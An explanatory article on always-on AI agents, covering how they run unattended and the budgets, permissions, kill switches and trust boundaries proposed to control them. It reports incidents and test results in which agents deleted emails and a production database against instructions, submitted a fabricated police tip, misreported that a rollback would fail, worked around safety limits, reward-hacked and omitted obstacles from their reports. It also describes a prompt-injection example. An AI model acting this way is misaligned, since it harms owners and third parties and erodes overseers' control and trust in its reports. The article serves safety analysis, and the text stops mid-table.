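# Always-on AI agents: budgets, trust boundaries and controls for when no one is watching

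## What is an always-on agent, and what changes when nobody is watching?

An always-on agent is an AI agent that keeps state between sessions and acts on timers or events without a fresh request from a person. It might draft replies to its owner's email overnight, watch the price of a television for a month, or repair a company's software builds when they break. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which does nothing until somebody types, it can start work at three in the morning because an email arrived, using its owner's accounts while the owner is asleep.

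Such agents reached a mass market in 2026. Meta released one called Muse on September 8, and OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, which it described in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". With earlier assistants, much of the safety came from the person at the screen, who could read a proposed action and reject it. When nobody is watching, other controls must replace that check: limits on time and money, boundaries on what the agent can access, rules for when an action needs approval but nobody is there to give it, and ways to stop the agent and undo its work.

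### The agent loop

An always-on agent runs on the same basic loop as any other agent. At its centre is a language model, which only reads and writes text. It does so in tokens, short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers usually charge by the token. The harness, ordinary software around the model, does everything else. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far.
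2. The model replies with a tool call, a request such as "search the inbox for invoices from March".
3. The harness carries out the call or refuses it.
4. The harness adds the result to the record and sends it back to the model.

The loop repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished or a question for a person. Many controls on an agent act at step 3. The model can output any request, but the email goes out only if the harness sends it.

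Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses an expense claim as its worked example. The agent reads each photographed receipt, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. The company's system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The model has no information about the cap, so it pauses for approval to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then continues once approved. Anthropic adds that the harness might include an instruction to flag anything over $100. The model can lose track of an instruction, which is just more text for it to read, whereas a check in the harness's code runs every time.

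Much of the work happens in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can use. An agent may also start subagents, which are other agents that each do part of its work. Any agent that reads content from outside sources is open to prompt injection, in which the agent obeys text in an email, web page or file that it should treat only as data. Anthropic's example is an email telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger.

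### A day in five parts

An always-on agent differs from other agents in the machinery around the loop. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, divides that machinery into an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. As an invented example, an agent with these parts could handle email and bookings for the owner of a bicycle repair shop.

At 2:10 a.m. a customer writes that her brakes have failed again. The mail service sends the agent's server a short automatic notice, known as a webhook. A small program writes the notice to a durable list called the event inbox, usually a database table, and a background worker takes events off the list and starts the model runs. Anthropic warns that without the inbox, two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. If the customer writes again at 2:11, her second email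 can wait in the inbox until the first run ends. Otherwise two runs might offer her different appointments.

The run opens a session, which is the transcript of its messages and tool calls. The harness then loads what earlier runs saved to memory, in this case that the shop fitted those brake pads nine days ago and that the owner repeats faulty work for free. Old transcripts would be a poor substitute for this memory. In the Google tutorial *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, Saboo and Dong (2026) say that a model resuming after a three-day pause with a huge dump of history often invents intermediate steps, including approvals that nobody gave. They recommend storing the current state explicitly, apart from the conversation. The owner can correct an invented approval if she is in the room, but at 2 a.m. the agent can act on it as if it were real.

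The model drafts an apology that offers a slot at 9:30. Whether the agent may send it depends on its permissions. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), an owner can let the Muse agent read email without letting it send any. For many tasks, the owner can also choose whether the agent must ask each time and how long an approval lasts, but purchases need approval every time. The shop's owner has allowed only reading and drafting.

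So the draft goes to the outbox, the part that carries the agent's work to people. TinyFat's *The Outbox Pattern*, documentation for a small agent platform, describes a simple version in which the agent writes each email as a file in a folder and the platform sends it. The agent never needs the email credentials, the platform retries a failed send, and the owner can inspect every outgoing message.

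An outbox can also hold actions until people are awake. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) proposes that if finishing an action would notify a specific person, interrupt them or create an expectation of them, it should wait for their waking hours unless it is urgent. The agent can still do the preparation overnight. AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents* applies a similar idea to the agent's owner, who hears from the agent only when it has finished or is stuck.

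The run saves a note that a reply awaits approval, then ends. At 7:00 a timer starts another run to check whether a supplier has shipped some wheels. Timers, like events, need durable storage. On the platform described in Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, stored schedules survive hibernation and restarts, but timers held in a program's working memory do not. At 8:00 a timer delivers the morning summary. The owner approves the reply at 8:20, and her approval arrives as another event, which starts a final run to send the email.

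Counting the customer's second message, that makes five runs. At four minutes each, they take 20 minutes, or 1.4% of the day. The agent is idle the rest of the time and uses no tokens. Anthropic points out that "always on" describes the user's experience and not the software, and Cloudflare calls its agents "durable identities, not always-on processes". This makes the agent harder to control, because ending the current run does not end the agent. The next timer or email will start another run.

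### Two definitions, and a case that divides them

Anthropic defines always-on agents as stateful and proactive: they carry context from one session to the next, and they act without direct supervision. Researchers have proposed a broader definition. For Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of the research literature, an agent is always-on if its behaviour at a given time depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. They set three conditions:

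- The agent has a persistent identity, so that the same agent is recoverable after a restart.
- It maintains durable state of its own, which it can change.
- It can use that state in later actions.

Nothing in the list requires the agent to start itself.

An agent that runs around the clock but wipes its state between requests is not always-on under either definition. The definitions differ on a chatbot that has saved memory but runs only when its user opens it. Ding and colleagues count it as always-on, since what it saved last month can shape what it does today. Anthropic's definition excludes it because it never acts unless someone asks.

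The broader definition is reasonable because stored state can cause problems even when the user is present. If an agent forgets everything, a designer can check each episode separately by confirming that the prompt is clean and that the agent has authority for its tool calls. That check isn't enough once the agent keeps state. A saved credential, for instance, can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. But the chatbot's user is at least present when each piece of work begins. For the problem of replacing an absent person, the narrower definition fits better because it covers only systems that both keep state and start work on their own.

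### Tasks that end and responsibilities that don't

Agents that run in the background don't all pose the same problem. In their tutorial, Saboo and Dong build an agent that takes a new employee through two weeks of onboarding. It sends a welcome packet, waits days for signatures, has a subagent create accounts, waits again for a laptop to arrive and sends a schedule for the first day. The agent keeps state and wakes on events, so it meets even the narrower definition. But the steps are known in advance and the job ends, so a designer can require approval at each step and shut the agent down when it finishes.

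A scheduled task repeats without growing. *The Agentic Runtime*, from the newsletter aicentral, describes the routines that Anthropic added to its coding agent, Claude Code, in April 2026. A routine combines a prompt, a code repository and a trigger, such as a nightly schedule, and runs to completion in Anthropic's cloud even when the developer's laptop is closed. Older scheduled scripts tended to halt at an unexpected error, whereas a routine tries another approach. This is useful, but it also means the owner can't list in advance everything the routine will do.

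Scheduled agents used to depend more on the user's laptop. In February, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that scheduled tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. A task that missed its time ran when the computer woke up. Willison wanted a cloud version, and most users probably would too, but the limitation gave users a crude way to stop the agent by closing the laptop, without anyone having to design an off switch.

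An always-on agent can also have open-ended responsibilities. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents dots as assistants for "ongoing responsibilities", such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill or looking out for apartments within a budget. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*, a reviewer explains that ChatGPT is for a question or a task, while a dot can take charge of something over a longer period. Even a dot with no assigned task does background research, though in a read-only mode, according to The Indian Express. A task like "look after my bills" has no final step and no natural amount of work, so somebody has to set a limit from outside.

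### How many people use them

Muse has the best usage figures. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), but the number of accounts overstates use. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, published a few weeks after the launch, cites internal data showing that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in some way. The other million or so may have been reading what Muse sent them without prompting it. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on October 21 that about a quarter of the 10 million used Muse on a typical day, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

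On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan and said that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). This public figure is a rough upper limit on how many subscribers could have a dot, and gives little indication of how many do.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that began as a weekend project in November 2025, is even harder to count because it runs on people's own devices. By August 26, 2026, its code repository had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Stars are bookmarks and forks are copies of the code, so both show interest more than use. Together, the figures support a claim of a few million regular users by October 2026, nearly all of them new.

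Anthropic attributes the revival to falling prices and better judgment in recent models. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, switching from its Opus 5 model to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78%, while the saving on typical workloads was 40%. Anthropic sells these models and has reason to present them favorably, but the trend matters because long unattended work is getting cheaper faster than short exchanges are.

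### What a person at the screen supplies

A person who sits with an agent does at least four jobs: noticing problems, answering the agent's questions, watching the cost and stopping the agent when necessary. Anthropic says of its hosted agents that when no one is reliably there to review what they do, "the limits have to be built into the system itself" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, 2026).

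Noticing comes first because the other three depend on it. A Muse user can watch the agent browse and take over at any point. One user told a reporter, in NEPM's *AI agents can save you money*, that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. Someone watching might well have caught that before the agent sent the message. When nobody is watching, a sandbox and other trust boundaries can block some actions, and fixed rules or a reviewer model can check each tool call before the harness carries it out. Logs help too, but only afterwards, when the address has already been shared.

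The expense agent needed an answer about the hotel cap. Anthropic found that users interrupt its Claude models only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often. So the harder the work an owner leaves behind, the more questions are likely to go unanswered. When no one is there to answer, approval rules have to determine which actions can go ahead under a standing permission, which can go to a reviewer model, and which must wait or fail. Anthropic also reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, so a person's approval is not always a meaningful check even when they are present.

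Attention to cost is the easiest of the four to overlook. A person watching an agent repeat the same failing repair gets bored or alarmed and stops it. The harness lets it continue unless a developer has set a runtime budget and a limit on purchases. According to aicentral, a session with Anthropic's hosted agents cost eight cents an hour plus tokens in April 2026. An agent stuck in a loop for eight hours overnight would run up 64 cents in session fees, so nearly all of a large bill would come from tokens, which a timer alone does not measure.

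Stopping an agent is often hard. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, saw it deleting her inbox, could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, as Fortune (2026) and Willison recount. OpenAI has since announced an activity view where users can follow a dot's tasks and stop them, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Such a remote kill switch would address Yue's problem with the phone, but someone still has to be awake and watching to use it. When nobody is watching, the agent needs a circuit breaker, which halts it after a set pattern such as repeated failures, or a lease, which is a permission that expires unless renewed.

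Away mode is a descriptive term for the rules that apply when no person can answer the agent, not a setting in any particular product. It can apply at any hour, since an owner on a plane at noon is as unreachable as one asleep at midnight. Software usually can't tell either from an owner who has seen the question and ignored it. The harness can detect only that it asked and no answer came. In the bicycle shop, away mode let the agent read the complaint, look up the repair and draft a reply, but held the email until 8:20. If the customer had also demanded a refund, the safe default would have been to fail closed and not move any money until the owner woke up.

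## What has gone wrong when agents ran unattended?

Public accounts of always-on agents causing harm are still scarce, partly because the products are so new. The failures described in enough detail to reconstruct come from 2025 and 2026 and involve three set-ups: a personal agent with access to an inbox, an automated test that visited random websites, and a coding agent connected to a company's live database. In all three, someone had written instructions meant to prevent the agent from causing harm, but nothing outside the model enforced them.

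### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue, the Meta alignment director who had to run to her computer to stop her OpenClaw agent, had taken precautions. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". She had also tested it for weeks on a low-stakes inbox, where it behaved well. On her real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

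Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts her explanation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the harness compresses the earlier material into a summary, a process called compaction, and the model continues from that summary. Yue's test inbox was small, but her real one was big enough to trigger compaction, and she believes the summary left out her instruction to wait. She wasn't sure this was the full explanation. Before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, and she wondered afterwards whether she had missed one.

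Yue noticed while the agent was deleting her emails, but an owner who was asleep would not have found out until morning. Accounts differ slightly on how far the agent got. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry says that it reportedly "tried to delete" the emails, whereas her own post describes deletion in progress.

The harness had no check on the delete command. The agent needed only to read emails and write suggestions, so Yue could have withheld permission to delete if the software had offered her a simple way to do so. Her rule existed only as text in the model's context, and it stopped working once that text was gone. Her weeks of testing could not reveal this because the small inbox never filled the context window. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*,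 but that promise was also just text that the next compaction could remove.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. An automated process had the model invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which banned purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but did not rule out filling in and sending a form.

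One of the random pages belonged to a police site that collects tips. At 11:27 p.m. the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

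Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The department, which had not noticed the tip either, called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic stopped the automated process when it found the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. Officials did not explain why, so it's hard to credit anyone with a safeguard. Anthropic was missing two controls, a technical limit on form submissions and effective review of transcripts. The harness could have blocked submissions on live websites or allowed them only on approved sites. Instead, the instructions listed forbidden actions, and such a list fails as soon as the agent comes across something its author didn't think of. Anthropic had a transcript of the episode, but for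 ten weeks apparently nobody had looked at the relevant part or set up software to flag it.

### A database deleted during a freeze

The best-known case of an agent deleting production data (the live records a business depends on) happened in July 2025. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about the experiment on X. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a database command that wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

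Lemkin found out quickly because he was working with the agent every day. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier copy of the database, would not work, but he tried one and got the data back. An owner who read the same claim in a morning summary might have believed it and started rebuilding the records by hand, or let the agent rebuild them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that such a deletion should never be possible and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. That trust boundary had been missing. With it in place, the agent could have experimented on the development database, and the same mistaken command would have destroyed only test data. The freeze could also have prevented the deletion if Replit had enforced it by removing the agent's permission to write to the database.

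### Four kinds of failure

These failures have different causes, so a control that prevents one can be useless against another.

An honest mistake, or slip, happens when an agent pursues the right task and interprets its rules correctly but still errs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that covers the Philadelphia tip, includes other unwanted submissions, some of which look like slips. Search Engine Journal describes a test in which Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. If Yue's explanation is right, her case was also a slip, because the model no longer had her instruction when it deleted the emails. Better-worded instructions don't help much with slips, but blocking the action in the harness or making it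 easy to undo does.

An agent can misread an instruction and follow it in a way the writer didn't mean. The Philadelphia tip fits best in this category. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis could change this view. A human assistant would understand without being told that sample text doesn't belong in a murder inquiry. Clearer instructions can prevent a particular misreading, but only if the person writing them foresees it.

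None of the three cases involved an attacker, but always-on agents are unusually exposed to outside manipulation, such as prompt injection, because strangers can start a run by sending a message and can try again as often as they like. The defences mostly restrict what the agent can reach.

In the remaining kind, the agent works around a restriction to finish its task. Anthropic calls this "persistence", and Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, notes that the company puts most of the behaviour in its report under that heading. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, then used a flaw in the software to run its calculations on the university's server. In another case, Mythos 5 got public records from a state agency's database without paying the fee while a researcher inside Anthropic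 was using it. Several models doing ordinary work also used link-shortening services to get around a length limit on the tool that fetches web pages. That limit was a safety control, which Anthropic had set partly to block prompt injection.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than its earlier security incidents. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that models from Anthropic and OpenAI gained access to outside organisations' real systems during security testing in 2026.

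Persistence is the most awkward of the four for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended. Owners want an agent to try another approach when the first one fails, but the same tendency can lead it to bypass a barrier that somebody put there on purpose. A person watching can often tell whether the agent has hit a fault or a deliberate restriction. When nobody is watching, the agent has to tell the difference itself, or the barrier has to be strong enough to stop it.

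Real incidents don't always fit one category. Lemkin's agent changed the database despite an explicit instruction in its conversation to freeze changes, which could have been a slip, a misreading or a workaround. It later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation after the event is newly generated text and weak evidence of what caused the action.

### How often Astra oversteps in office tasks

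Several organisations now measure how often models act outside their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model that powered dots at launch, includes a test of computer and browser use in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. OpenAI made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but ensured that each could be completed safely. The test counts how often the model causes an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data.

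OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, instructions that list when the model must pause and ask the user. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
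| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Working around a restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some categories have higher rates than the overall figure, so they must cover only the tasks where that kind of outcome was at issue.

Astra, the newer model, is much safer on this test. The policy helped Sol a lot and Astra only a little, because Astra overstepped less often without it. But the policy works by sending questions to the user. If the user is asleep, pausing to ask still prevents a bad payment but leaves the job unfinished until morning. For an always-on agent, the results with the policy are therefore better evidence of harm avoided than of work completed. Astra's remaining errors are concentrated in payments and data leaks, which are hard to reverse.

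The bottom row of the table shows no workarounds by Astra, but another test in the same system card found them in 19% of trials. Sol's rate in that test was 64%. Each trial begins just after the model has run into a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and OpenAI counts any attempt to get the job done another way that violates the spirit of the restriction. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the surrounding safeguards, many of which would plausibly have stopped the attempts. Still, a reader who saw only one of these tests could conclude either that Astra never works around restrictions or that it does so about a fifth of the time.

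### Tests designed for dots

In the system card's appendix on dots, OpenAI examines whether long, proactive work makes the same model behave worse. It repeated the barrier test with simulated time budgets, giving the model a deadline, a clock and a way to wait. More time alone did not make the model more likely to push past a barrier. The rate of workarounds was 17.2% with four minutes, 15.4% with four hours and 15.0% with a simulated year, though OpenAI cautions that the model may have engaged less with the year-long task because it was so unusual.

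Changes in permission matter more for an agent that works for weeks. An owner might let it book travel on Monday and withdraw that permission on Wednesday, halfway through a booking. OpenAI tested this with 49 episodes, each with one task and one change partway through. Dots passed 45 (91.8%), including all 17 in which permission was explicitly changed. OpenAI says the four failures involved some ambiguity about what the agent was allowed to do.

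That is a good result, but the test was small. An agent that mishandled 16% of explicit permission changes would still handle 17 in a row correctly about one time in 20, so the test can't rule out a failure rate that would alarm most owners.

In a harder test, each episode chained together an initial task, five or ten related tasks and a final task in the same persistent environment. The limits of the agent's authority often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the agent had to infer them from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe violations, such as serious exposure of data or substantial loss, but it did find moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. Moderate violations occurred in 8.6% of episodes with five related tasks and 19.7% of episodes with ten.

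Some increase is inevitable, because more tasks mean more chances to go wrong. If every task carried the same independent chance of a violation, the 8.6% rate over seven tasks would imply a chance of about 1.3% per task, and about 14% of twelve-task episodes would have violations. The observed rate was higher, at 19.7%. The difference could be noise, or leftover material from earlier tasks may make later ones riskier. An always-on agent could get through twelve tasks in a day or two, and neither the seven-task nor the twelve-task chain comes close to a month of work in one owner's accounts. The violations were mild, but an absent owner is least likely to notice that kind.

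OpenAI tested whether outsiders could manipulate dots by sending it 100 batches of 500 simulated emails. In each batch, 166 emails were attacks written by another AI model. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Astra did less well on a broader set of attacks, from the security company Gray Swan, that also covered coding and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol.

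Human testers also found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and confirmations, and OpenAI changed its policies in response. The company says the remaining attacks usually need a lot of preparation, plus either advanced techniques or a highly permissive prompt from the user. The permissive prompt is a concern for unattended agents because an owner who wants work finished overnight has good reason to write one.

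Finally, OpenAI reran the workplace tasks inside the software that operates dots, keeping only the cases most likely to go wrong. Severe misbehaviour occurred in 0.84% of trials, slightly less often than when the same model ran in OpenAI's coding tool. The always-on set-up did not seem to make Astra behave worse on individual tasks, but OpenAI's results do show problems when tasks accumulate.

### Gray Swan's comparison of models

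OpenAI wrote and graded most of these tests itself. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, provides an outside comparison. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check without properly doing the job. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. An agent could make a similar mistake in its owner's accounts, so the benchmark is relevant even to people who never give their agent a score to maximize.

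Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model in the system card, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of model may therefore matter more than many of the settings an owner can change. This is a particular problem for software such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own devices, because a user can switch to a cheaper model and the new model keeps every permission the old one had.

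Gray Swan thinks even the low scores deserve attention. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes it as saying that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, so a small rate "still adds up to frequent dishonest actions". An agent that met ten a day and cheated on 0.8% of them would cheat about once every 12 days. At 4.1%, it would cheat every two or three days. Ten a day is only a guess, though, and real opportunities may be less tempting than Gray Swan's scenarios.

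### Why the rate of harm is still unknown

The main obstacle to turning test results into a rate of harm is having to guess how often ordinary tasks give a model the opportunity to overstep. Suppose a model oversteps in 3% of tasks that contain some trap. It will overstep in 3 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks if one in ten contains a similar trap, but in only 3 of every 100,000 if one in a thousand does. A service that handles ten million tasks a week would have 30,000 incidents at the first rate and 300 at the second. The tests don't measure how common traps are in ordinary tasks, because their designers put one in every test task.

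Other features of the tests could make the estimate too high or too low. OpenAI ran many of them without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, which makes the results look worse than ordinary use. A model may also behave better when there are signs that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware of tests than GPT-6 Astra. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, but the newer one was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, which matters to an owner who relies on a morning summary.

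Anecdotes have a different problem. They don't show what share of unattended runs fail. Nobody knows how many people let OpenClaw tidy their inboxes that February without losing anything. Yue's story spread because she works on AI safety at Meta and told it well. A shop owner who lost 200 emails might have told only her family. Publicity can make dramatic failures seem more common than they are, while quiet failures go uncounted. The Philadelphia tip, for example, went unnoticed for 72 days even though it came from a company that studies this kind of behaviour.

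The closest thing to a measurement of ordinary use is OpenAI's simulation, which replayed more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks with Astra in place of the earlier model. A review of the model's written reasoning produced about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than with Sol. OpenAI describes the overall prevalence as very low, but warns that its internal traffic differs from outside use. Its engineers' coding sessions are also a poor guide to what happens when an agent manages someone else's bills for six months. To measure that, a provider would have to audit a random sample of customers' runs, including those that drew no complaints, and count the harmful actions and the total number of tasks.

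## How can running time and computing costs be capped?

Nobody knows how often unattended agents go wrong, but an owner can limit the damage, for example by setting a runtime budget. This is a limit, enforced outside the model, on an agent's running time, tokens, tool calls, changes or computing costs. Purchases that an agent makes on its owner's behalf need separate limits.

Computing costs can rise quickly. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a case study by Google's security firm Mandiant, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, the agent came across a corrupted value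 in a ledger, its formatting tool failed on the record, and it kept trying to correct the problem. It made more than four calls a second at about $3.33 each, so half an hour unattended would have cost about $25,000.

Smaller overruns turn up regularly in bug reports. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. In one, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the tool got into a loop while compacting its own history. Khan went looking for overspending, so the collection can't show how common it is. Developers often fixed a fault within days, but Khan found no case in which they did so before a user had paid for it.

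### What can be counted

The harness can count several things, but each count misses some failures. In the table, wall-clock time means elapsed time, including time the agent spends waiting.

| Limit on | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | A run that hangs or drags on for hours | A fast loop, like the accounting agent's |
| Model calls | A loop that keeps going back to the model | A few calls that each carry a huge record |
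| Tokens | Long records and long answers | Charges for anything but the model, such as rented servers |
| Tool calls | An agent that repeats a search or command | One tool call that does something expensive |
| Changes per hour | Bulk deletion or editing | A single harmful change, or slow damage below the limit |
| Subagents running at once | An agent that starts dozens of helpers | One subagent stuck in a loop |
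| Money paid for computing | Any expensive mix of the above | Charges that never pass through the harness |

A spending cap is the most useful single limit because it covers many kinds of waste, but it doesn't cover everything an owner cares about. Deleting an email costs almost nothing, so a spending cap would not have helped Summer Yue, who lost 200 emails. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of them.

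A token limit does not cap what an agent spends on other services, such as rented servers. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes an agent told to scan a network run by hobbyists. It rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and ran up $6,531 in 24 hours on a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Nearly all of the bill was for servers, so the agent could have stayed well within a token limit. The owner needed a cap on the cloud account or on the tool that rents the servers.

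Developers sometimes limit the number of steps an agent can take as a substitute for limiting its spending, often because their software has no better option. This works badly because one step can cost many times more than another. Khan tested the step limits in three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, on a task that loops. With the wordiest model, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the intended dollar cap.

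### Alerts, soft limits and hard caps

In a product, "limit" can mean an alert, a soft limit or a hard cap. An alert only sends somebody a message. A soft limit lets the work continue but changes how it proceeds, for example by switching to a cheaper model at 80% of the budget or telling the agent to finish up. Once a hard cap is reached, the harness blocks the next paid call, whatever the model outputs.

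An alert is little use if the owner is asleep, and a fast loop can spend a lot before even a prompt owner stops it. The accounting agent was spending about $830 a minute, so taking ten minutes to stop it after an alert would have cost another $8,300.

A prepaid balance doesn't cap spending if the account tops itself up without a limit. In *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026), the journalist Reed Albergotti describes returning from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. An agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, had been reviewing the same data repeatedly on a computer that Albergotti could reach only remotely and wasn't checking. The account topped itself up each time the balance ran out, and Albergotti had never set a limit on the top-ups, so the charges reached just under $500. The software executive Branden Jenkins was similarly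 surprised, according to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*, because his account refilled in steps of $1,000.

A provider can also raise a cap without the owner noticing. AIChief, summarising reports in The Register, describes a Sydney developer who believed his Google account was capped at $250 and woke up to charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars. Google's systems had automatically moved him to a higher billing tier, which raised the cap. Only the owner should therefore be able to raise a hard cap.

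### Why the model can't keep the count

Asking the agent to stay within a stated budget is simpler but unreliable. An instruction in the prompt can get lost or be ignored, as with Yue's inbox, and models are bad at judging what their work will cost.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The researchers first recorded each model doing a task with no budget. Then they replayed the recording to the same model, one step at a time, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks included puzzles, web research, software repairs and running a simulated warehouse.

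All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, in every kind of task. Of the runs that eventually failed, the models still judged more than 70% feasible after using 60% of the budget, and they usually recognised failure only in the last fifth. A model's success at the task did not reliably predict how well it estimated costs. In web research, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but its estimated range contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time. Newer models have replaced these five and may well do better.

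The models' warnings were still useful. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs as soon as the model labelled them impossible, they saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, and the success rate fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The model's own estimate is therefore a reasonable basis for a soft limit, backed by a hard cap.

An agent might plan better if it knew the cap was real. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this on small program repairs in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* Their main comparison used 136 buggy programs, four runs for each condition and a cap that allowed roughly two attempts. Some agents were told their budget, some got no message, and some got a placebo, an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

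| Condition | Runs that fixed the program | Tokens per fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, no message | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
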